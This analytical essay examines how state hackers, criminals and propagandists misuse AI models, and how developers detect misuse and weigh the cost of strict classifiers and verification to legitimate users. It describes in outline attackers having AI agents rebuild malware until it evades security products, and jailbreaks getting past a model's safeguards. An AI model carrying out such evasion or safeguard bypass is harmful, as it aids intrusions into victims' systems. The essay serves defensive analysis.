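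North Korean IT workers also used AI to do work that seemed beyond their own skills. These workers take remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities and send the money home, in breach of international sanctions. North Korea used to train them for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. The workers Anthropic caught seemed unable to do basic programming or write professional English without Claude, but they passed interviews and kept their jobs. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with current employment, and 10% was interview preparation.

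The FBI estimates that these employment schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure covers the schemes as a whole, and nobody has calculated how much AI adds to it. OpenAI had also reported deceptive employment schemes in June 2025. The workers benefited almost entirely from help with legitimate tasks, so refusing most of their requests would have made no sense. The activity was harmful because of who the workers were, and Anthropic found many of the accounts through public reporting and tips from partners.

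The Chinese espionage campaign GTG-1002, which Anthropic disclosed that November, combined this kind of automation with a professional team.

### A flaw that criminals probably found with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believes attackers used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Prominent criminal groups had worked together to plan a mass attack on users of a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password. Google alerted the tool's developers and says its discovery may have prevented the attack.

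Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. Google had only the code to examine, not a conversation with the model. The code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model helped find the flaw, because the criminals could have found it themselves and then asked a model to write the code.

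The type of flaw also gives some support to Google's view. The tool's programmers had built in a mistaken assumption about when to trust a user. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and mishandled input, but a language model can compare what code does with what its author seems to have intended. Although the flaw was previously unknown, its power was limited because an attacker still needed a valid password.

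Google's report gives a clearer example of scale. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google says the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

### Spies, thieves and students in 2026

The hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve much more automation than those from a year earlier. GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic's evidence and public reporting link to Midnight Blizzard, the hackers who broke into US government agencies in 2020 through the software company SolarWinds. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. It stole emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took the complete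 development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, but its most distinctive gain was speed. Normally, spies build malware, security companies learn to recognise it, and the spies must spend time building more. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. People still chose the targets, and they stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, though it says attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory" and doesn't report how long the rebuilding took.

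If the group is Midnight Blizzard, it was already among the most capable in the world, so Claude may have added little to its skills. In July 2026, Microsoft separately described one of the group's methods, which was to compromise companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. That supports Anthropic's account of what the group did, but it can't show how much AI helped.

The models helped GTG-50014, a group of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, steal data faster and from more organisations. After breaking into one software provider, the group extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, it went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. It also stole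 more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

These criminals typically set a general goal, such as getting data from a list of targets, and let the agents work out the rest. Anthropic thinks they often didn't understand the systems they stole from. But Anthropic doesn't say how long an experienced thief would have needed without AI, so the times alone don't show how much faster the affiliates had become. ShinyHunters was carrying out large data thefts years before such agents existed.

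GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also got into a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them.

The group's main innovation was to have AI agents search for unknown software flaws around the clock, even while the operators were away. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in network devices in a month, though models also report flaws that don't exist. In their own laboratory, the operators did confirm several flaws in a major security product. People built and adjusted the system, read its results and took part in the intrusions.

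CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes this as the work of two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates. One of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. They were training for this profession, so the case is weak evidence of what complete beginners can do.

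### Cheap propaganda, few readers

Influence operations have gained much less, if measured by how many real people they reach. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of OpenAI's first five cases, in 2024, scored above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Category Two means that material spread through several communities on one platform or through one community on several platforms. Category Six means that it led to a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence.

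Most of the cases from 2026 are still in the lower half of the scale:

| Category | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, June to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kenyan political tweets | Two Chinese campaigns about US technology policy |
| Two | French advertising agency; Malaysian election platform; Iranian exile group | None |
| Three | Iranian propaganda institutions; Bangladeshi fake news; United Arab Emirates campaign | Russian fake institute |
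| Four | Central African radio operation | Iranian fake journalists |
| Five | None | Russian sham research centre |
| Six | None | None |

Anthropic did not rate its ninth case, in which Russian state-media staff used Claude as a news desk. OpenAI said the Chinese campaigns it reported, which blamed data centres for high electricity bills and criticised US tariffs, got little or no response. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that OpenAI placed the fake institute at the low end of Category Three and that most of its posts had few views.

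The two companies don't seem to apply the scale in the same way. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, despite finding no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI uses Category Two for activity on several platforms without a significant breakout, so it would probably have rated the operation lower.

Early ratings can also be too high. In 2024 OpenAI gave Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, a rating of Three because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI lowered the rating to Two and noted that the operation's main X account had 172 followers as of that August.

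The Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 were the first that the company had rated as high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026). During protests in Bolivia in May, the Russian group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government's public denial shows that the claim had spread widely enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it.

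The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The same operators also generated social media comments in bulk, but these attracted little attention.

AI seems to explain only a small part of this success. Antoniuk reports that much of the Russian centre's published material was original research by employees in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT for forged documents, scripts for fake recordings and updates to their bosses. People read the Iranian articles because real editors published them. OpenAI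 said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

Anthropic's cases fit this explanation. Genuine reach was widest where state media distributed the material, and the Central African operation was rated Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day. A model can write a thousand posts as easily as ten, but the operator still has to find people who will read them. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, also found that AI-enabled operations still have limited ability to reach real audiences. In May 2026, Google said that AI had not given the propagandists it tracks any breakthrough capabilities.

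These groups saved a lot of labour. The Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to produce campaign plans, manuals and lists of targets, which Anthropic estimates would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Saving this labour may let a government run more operations, even if each one reaches as few people as before.

The scale measures how widely material spreads, so an operation with a low rating can still be harmful. GTG-84006, which Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, rated only a Two. It had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, imitate him and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an impostor. The group also sorted people inside Iran by city, politics and arrest history, and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of them. These records could endanger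 those people if the Iranian authorities obtained them.

### Whether lone attackers have caught up with states

OpenAI said in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods and had gained no new offensive capabilities from its models. Anthropic's September 2026 report sounds very different, saying that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals.

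Timing explains part of the difference. Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, when attackers had better models and could download free software for running them as teams of agents. But timing can't explain all of it, because Anthropic published its extortion and ransomware cases two months before OpenAI's report.

The attackers also used the two companies' products differently. GTG-2002 had Claude Code act directly inside victims' networks, so Anthropic could see the intrusions as they happened. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's report got code from ChatGPT and, as far as OpenAI could tell, assembled it elsewhere. OpenAI would have had trouble seeing any large gain in such a case.

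Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, in which attackers probably gained more from AI than usual. In February 2026, OpenAI still described attackers as typically combining AI with traditional tools. That can be true of most attackers while a few groups delegate nearly all their work to AI agents.

The companies may differ most in what they count as a gain. OpenAI asked whether its models had given hackers anything they couldn't have got from public sources. By that test, the British ransomware seller may have gained nothing from Claude, since anyone can look up how encryption works. Anthropic counts the labour and skill a model supplies, and by that measure the seller gained a great deal, because the seller apparently couldn't have turned that information into a working product without Claude. The companies largely agree about the attackers' methods. Anthropic says that the attacks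 in its 2026 report are familiar and that none depended on an entirely novel technique, even though some attackers found new flaws.

Anthropic's best evidence that individuals can now run large campaigns is GTG-50029, the lone activist who attacked European political parties and media. The wide range of techniques among the 832 banned accounts also supports this conclusion, as do the tests in which the strongest US models, with safeguards off, usually completed a simulated attack on a corporate network.

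But states use AI too, so the gap narrows only if AI helps individuals more than it helps states. If AI doubles the number of targets each can attack, a state that could attack ten times as many as an individual still can. Individuals are likely to gain more, because they lack the staff that states already have, and a model can do much of that staff's work. However, Anthropic doesn't measure the two gains separately. States also have advantages that a model can't supply, such as steady funding, intelligence about whom to target and protection from arrest at home.

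## How developers detect misuse, and what stricter checks cost legitimate users

A developer that suspects misuse can block a single request, investigate the user, close accounts or warn other people. Honest users sometimes look like attackers, so the developer needs more evidence for a more drastic response. A researcher can retry a blocked request but may lose weeks of work if the developer closes their account.

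### From a blocked request to a ban

Classifiers act while the user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic uses them on its Opus and Sonnet models to block two kinds of hacking request. The first, "prohibited use", covers work with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware. The second, "high-risk dual use", includes building tools for penetration tests. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for an exemption from the second block, but not the first.

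When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the user can choose to have the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This "safety margin" makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. It also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only harmless work. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate honest users.

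Classifiers that read one request at a time miss projects that users have split across several requests, so investigators also study behaviour across sessions. Guru and colleagues say that automated safeguards and human investigators together found the 832 banned accounts in their study. Anthropic then extended its classifiers to cover behaviour that the highest-risk accounts shared.

Investigators can also start from who the users are. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Investigators who look for dangerous research this way have to read a lot of innocent work.

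Once one account looks suspicious, investigators search for others that belong to the same people. In 2026, Anthropic found a reseller's account that shared network infrastructure with a group of fake accounts the company had already banned. In the dating-app case, Anthropic closed a set of throwaway organisations as well as the accounts that the studio's employees held directly. If it had closed only the organisations, the employees could have kept building the apps.

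A ban helps most when it comes early. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the platform's later stages against real people. But S2T had advertised a similar product by 2023, so it may be able to finish this one without Claude.

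Developers can learn useful information from a case even if the attacker carries on elsewhere. An Iranian group, GTG-30005, used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces from public information, including the names of personnel in photo captions. Anthropic banned the account and shared its findings with government authorities, who could then see which public sources exposed information about the ships. Anthropic also worked with victims after the ShinyHunters thefts. A company that knows about a theft can replace its stolen credentials, which protects it whichever model the thief uses next.

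A ban can't recover stolen data or disable finished software, such as the surveillance platform in Mali. It also stops the developer from seeing what the user does, unless the user returns. The banned life-science platform returned, and Anthropic learned from its later activity that some of the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Delaying a ban might reveal more, but the harm would continue.

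### Identity checks

Asking only suspicious accounts for proof of identity spares most customers the check, but a determined criminal may still pass it. GTG-50020, the group that attacked AI companies, had stockpiled identity-verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. Anthropic doesn't report that the group got Claude accounts this way.

Checking every user at short notice may be impossible. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that required the company to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

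The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and an open-weight model. If so, Fable 5's users lost the model for almost three weeks because of a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says government researchers also tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

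### Tips between companies

OpenAI noted in February 2026 that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. A company that bans a user may therefore need to warn other companies.

In the GTG-54004 case, a tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic detect misuse. OpenAI had noticed that someone it had removed for political manipulation in Kenya was active again. Anthropic searched its platform and found one account producing tweets in batches of 50. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart before the 2027 election.

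Anthropic might have struggled to spot this account without the tip. The user also promoted shops and consumer brands, using the same template word for word. A request for 50 cheerful tweets about a minister looks much like an ordinary marketing request for 50 about a product.

Anthropic closed the account and built detections for the user's habits. It found no evidence of government involvement and could not identify who had ordered the tweets. The operation had reached only Category One on the Breakout Scale, so ending it probably prevented little harm. The tip matters more as evidence that two competitors can follow a user from one service to the other. An honest user could lose both accounts because of a mistaken tip, which is a good reason for the second company to investigate for itself, as Anthropic did.

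Companies have also begun to share information about jailbreaks. After the export controls, Anthropic started drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do

- how many kinds of attack it helps with

- how little effort an attacker needs to use it

- how easily someone can find it

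A jailbreak that unlocks only what weaker models already offer would score low on the first criterion, no matter who discovers it. In July, Anthropic published its current thinking and asked for outside criticism. It has also promised to share its threat reports with the US government before publishing them.

### Three biology projects that the classifier let through

Botulinum toxin is extremely poisonous, and several countries have tried to make a weapon from it. Doctors also use tiny doses to treat migraines. Much of biology is dual use in this way, so a classifier often can't determine from a request whether the work will help or harm people.

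Anthropic describes three projects that its biology classifier did not stop. The first was the grant application from a reseller's customer, written for a state-associated laboratory, on how orthopoxviruses evade the immune system. Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it, including the central hypothesis and the experimental plan. The classifier allowed it because the application focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

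In another case, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and then a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Anthropic says the system could also produce harmful compounds, and that the researcher's citations showed they knew this.

The last project involved redesigning toxins for a national research programme. The researcher had Claude help write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep descriptions of some materials vague. The vagueness could be a sign of a secret weapons programme, but scientists also keep details vague to protect unpublished work.

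Anthropic says its classifier let the venom and toxin projects through by design. The company built the classifier to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons, and these projects involved trained scientists working on new compounds. This directly supports one part of the filtering claim, at least in biology, since this safeguard mainly stops unskilled users because its developer intended it to.

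Anthropic eventually banned both researchers for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. The location rule worked where the classifier could not, but it would also have applied to a scientist in those countries working on a harmless vaccine.

Anthropic concludes that in biology a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It therefore believes the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through trusted access programmes, which check a user's account and institution and record what the user does.

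These checks would help, but they establish who someone works for without showing the purpose of the work. A trusted access programme would probably reject the researchers in these three cases because of their countries or employers. It would then also reject most of the people behind those 35 research efforts, whose work was ordinary civilian science.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more honest requests than malicious ones. In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million requests about security, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 900 malicious requests and 9,990 honest ones.

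The classifier correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 misuse requests (90%) and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones (1%). About 8% of its flags are therefore correct (900 of 10,890). The table compares this classifier with a stricter one and a more precise one. The error rates for all three are invented.

| Classifier | Malicious requests caught | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
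|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 49,950 | about 2% |
| More precise: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.09% | 900 | about 900 | about 50% |

The stricter classifier catches 90 more malicious requests but wrongly flags 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 444 for each additional malicious request it catches. This tradeoff may be reasonable if a single malicious request could help someone start an epidemic, but not if it would only produce a better phishing email. Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning to justify its strict biology safeguards, since misuse could cause catastrophic harm.

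Banning someone over a single flag that has an 8% chance of being correct would be reckless. Sending the request to a weaker model makes more sense, because an honest user can usually still get some help.

The mistakes also mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack. If errors are independent, a security analyst who makes 100 requests a day, each with a 1% chance of a wrongful block, has about a 63% chance of at least one block that day (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, an analyst who works on malware will probably hit the same block repeatedly, while one who reviews access logs may never see it.

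### What honest users lost

Biologists had the most obvious complaint about stricter checks. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

A small test published by seconds0 in June used 120 harmless exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

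The safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology but only 11 of 15 in virology. With so few questions, that difference could be chance, but the classifier was clearly stopping ordinary schoolwork. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes a similar complaint from immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

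Anthropic retrained the classifier and announced in August that, in its own tests, the classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Students, patients and doctors should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The same month, in *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic called an access programme for scientists one of its highest priorities. Its own scientists used the restricted Mythos model, along with Opus, for that research, which gave them help that most outside biologists could not get. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026).

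The seconds0 test found no blocks in 15 questions about computer security, but this is weak evidence of how often security work is blocked. Exam questions cover concepts, while the classifiers mainly detect hands-on tasks. The sample is also so small that the true rate of blocks could be as high as 18%.

In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had suddenly started blocking security researchers from vulnerability analysis and exploit development that it had allowed a few days before. Tim Becker, one of those affected, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error every time. A sudden change like this can be more disruptive than a rule that applies from the start, because people have already built their work around the tool.

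In the tests behind the Amazon report, Fable 5 also refused to review open-source code for security problems. *16th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes this account from Kate Moussouris, a security expert who argued that the export controls harmed US cyber defence. Willison points out that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. By July, ordinary programmers were having trouble too. *False Positives*, published by it-daily, reported that Fable 5 could block a request or switch to an older model just because a project's files contained common security terms.

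Anthropic doesn't dispute that its safeguards make such mistakes. It said at the launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. That figure covers all users and subjects, so a biologist could still see a block every day while a programmer never sees one. It also doesn't show how many of the other sessions involved real misuse.

Anthropic apologised for hiding one kind of safeguard, which limited work on developing advanced language models. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make this safeguard visible. When a safeguard is hidden, users may blame their own work for the poor results instead of complaining or switching models.

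### How verification works and whom it leaves out

Security professionals can ask to be exempt from some of these blocks. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026, when it introduced three tiers. The table is based on the current rules in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
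| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

Anthropic approved some early applicants quickly. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports an approval within a few days. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked an analysis of a computer worm, then allowed the same analysis after Anthropic verified the applicant. Both accounts come from approved applicants, so they don't show how long applicants typically wait or how many Anthropic rejects.

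Independent testers can apply only for Defense Access, even if their job is breaking into systems with the owners' permission. Small testing firms can apply for Red Team Access, but those without a recognised credential need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Most applicants must also let Anthropic store their conversations, which may be impossible for companies that handle other people's confidential information.

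In an earlier version of the rules, Anthropic explained why it excludes some organisations. It considers whether someone could force an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. An honest security company can therefore be excluded because of the country it works in or its customers.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for the lower one, Daybreak Blue, if they are adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI doesn't offer Blue in every region. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for approved organisations. OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red users, so most independent researchers have to choose between the newest models and fewer refusals.

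Verification can also fail for no clear reason. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company complained that OpenAI had rejected their application even though the identity check had succeeded. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly, and a colleague on the same team had got into OpenAI's programme after a few tries. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme didn't allow appeals.

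OpenAI's current rules allow another attempt in some cases, but support staff still can't reverse a decision. OpenAI has also apologised after a technical error in its checks led it to remove some Daybreak Blue users' access, and those users had to apply again.

Both companies warn that verified users may still see refusals, including for permitted work. Both also impose security rules that make approved accounts harder to steal. Anthropic, for example, requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys.

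These rules offer less protection against a dishonest applicant. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned $7,000 in legitimate rewards for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. People who report flaws for rewards can apply for Defense Access, and a record of such payments would make them look trustworthy. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The checks still require a criminal either to give a name and leave a record or to steal someone else's identity.

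### Comparing the burden on attackers and honest users

SC Media reports that in Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task when nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could go back after a block succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

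The figures for honest users measure other things, such as the share of sessions that switched models or of exam questions that Fable 5 blocked. Nobody has published a measurement that compares both burdens on the same scale, so it's unclear from the available numbers whether a stricter classifier hinders attackers more than defenders. After the Amazon report, Anthropic announced that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It said the classifier would also flag harmless coding requests "more often", but gave no figure.

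A fair comparison could give attackers and defenders tasks of similar difficulty and record how much longer each group takes with the safeguards on. It would have to include time spent on verification, new accounts and other models. When a classifier sends a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, both groups get their answer from the weaker model. A security analyst may be able to recover the lost capability within days through verification, while an attacker has to steal access, find a jailbreak or wait for another model to catch up. A virologist without an invitation to Anthropic's biology programme could take longer to get help honestly than dishonestly, since the customers of the life-science platform had a competitor's model as soon as Claude refused.

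## What banned accounts can show about the users who were not caught

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from people who got some use out of a model before its developer caught them. The reports seldom include people who stopped at the first refusal, people who never tried because they expected a ban, or people who got help that the developer never noticed.

The filtering claim is largely about these missing people, so to test it, a researcher would have to count the unskilled users who gave up and the skilled ones the developer missed.

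### How detection and publication change the mix

A list of bans can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 unskilled and 50 skilled people get some harmful use from a model, and the developer catches 60% of the unskilled users and 20% of the skilled ones.

| Group | Unskilled | Skilled | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious users | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
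| Caught | 600 | 10 | 1.6% |
| Missed | 400 | 40 | 9.1% |

Skilled users are about a third as common in the ban records as in the whole group, and almost twice as common among the users the developer missed.

An analyst could correct for this by using the odds. The odds that a banned user is skilled equal the odds for all malicious users, multiplied by the ratio of the two catch rates:

10/600 = 50/1,000 × 20%/60%

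A developer can use its own bans to estimate the ratio of skilled to unskilled users among those it caught, but it doesn't know how the chances of catching each kind compare. If it were equally likely to catch both, the same 610 bans would mean that 1.6% of all malicious users were skilled. If it were only a tenth as likely to catch a skilled user as an unskilled one, the true share would be about 14%.

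Skilled users aren't always harder to catch. Sustained automated activity exposed the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002, and some state employees told Claude whom they worked for. Ban records may therefore exaggerate the share of skilled users in some areas, such as propaganda.

Choosing which cases to publish biases the picture in the other direction. Suppose the developer writes up only the 20 most striking of its 610 bans, and these include eight of the ten skilled users. Skilled users then make up 40% of the published cases, although they are under 5% of malicious users. Someone who reads only the case studies will greatly overestimate how skilled most malicious users are.

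The example still leaves out everyone who gave up at the first refusal. If 3,000 unskilled and 10 skilled users gave up, refusals stopped 75% of the unskilled users and 17% of the skilled ones, which fits the filtering claim. If 100 unskilled and 50 skilled users gave up, refusals stopped 9% of the unskilled users and half of the skilled ones. The bans and published cases would be the same in both scenarios.

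A developer could narrow this gap by publishing how many accounts stop making harmful requests after a refusal, but it still couldn't tell whether those users had given up or moved to another model.

### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's June 2026 study is less selective than the case studies, because the researchers did not choose accounts for being striking. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify what the users did. An account that Anthropic closed after one or two requests would probably have left too little detail, so people who failed quickly are likely to be missing from this study too.

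The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of hacking techniques. This produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which has three parts:

| Part | Maximum points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
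| Vulnerability | 35 | How much the model could help with the harm, and access through an API or coding tool |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added the components instead, so that an account that had produced working malware would stand out even if nobody had found a victim. The score therefore ranks accounts by how concerning they are and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

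About two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised computer to others in the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. They report that more people with low or moderate skill were using Claude during live intrusions, whereas earlier they had mostly used it to prepare for them.

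Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

If these results are typical of malicious users, unskilled people are getting serious help from Claude, which would be evidence that safeguards don't stop them.

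### How much the rise in risk shows

"Medium or higher" sounds more alarming than the scores behind it. Anthropic gave the first 11 months of the same data to the telecoms company Verizon for the 2026 edition of its yearly study of security breaches. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that this set contained 793 malicious users, of whom less than 1%, or at most seven, were rated high or critical. Even if all 39 accounts added in the larger set were high-risk, the share would still be below 6%. Nearly all of the rise was therefore from low risk to medium.

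A moderate increase in scores can move many accounts across a threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations raises the share above the threshold from 33% to 56%. That is a real change, but it doesn't mean the typical account became 1.7 times as dangerous.

The techniques changed less than the scores. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves of the year, and the most common ones stayed much the same. The use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes fit Anthropic's view that attackers are using AI at later stages of an intrusion, but they are small.

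Better detection could also explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers after it caught GTG-1002, near the middle of the study period. A classifier that gets better at recognising activity inside victims' networks will find more of it even if attackers haven't changed what they do. Anthropic could test this by comparing only the accounts that its older classifiers would have caught.

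Claude also became more capable during the year. Since the score includes how much the model could contribute to the harm, users who made the same requests might have scored higher in the second half. In that case the danger increased because the model improved, not because its users were more ambitious.

The result for lateral movement is partly circular. Guru and colleagues say it has one of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so accounts that used it would tend to score higher. It may still be a useful warning sign. To find out, Anthropic would also have to score honest security testers, who practise moving through networks too.

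### Why skill and risk may look unrelated

Claude graded the users' skill from their requests and their use of tools, and could easily have been wrong. It could underrate an expert who poses as a student, as members of the Iranian group MuddyWater did, or overrate someone who pastes in another person's code. The grade also depended on the quality of a user's tools, some of which Claude may have written itself.

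Random errors in the grades would make skill look less important than it is. If half the variation in grades were random error and the rest of the score were accurate, the true correlation would be about 0.40 (0.28 ÷ √0.5). Nobody outside Anthropic knows how accurate the grades were.

The way accounts were selected for the study could also weaken the correlation between skill and risk. Unskilled users who achieved nothing probably left too little detail to include, and skilled, dangerous users may have escaped detection. Without these two groups, the remaining accounts can show a weak correlation even if it is strong among malicious users as a whole.

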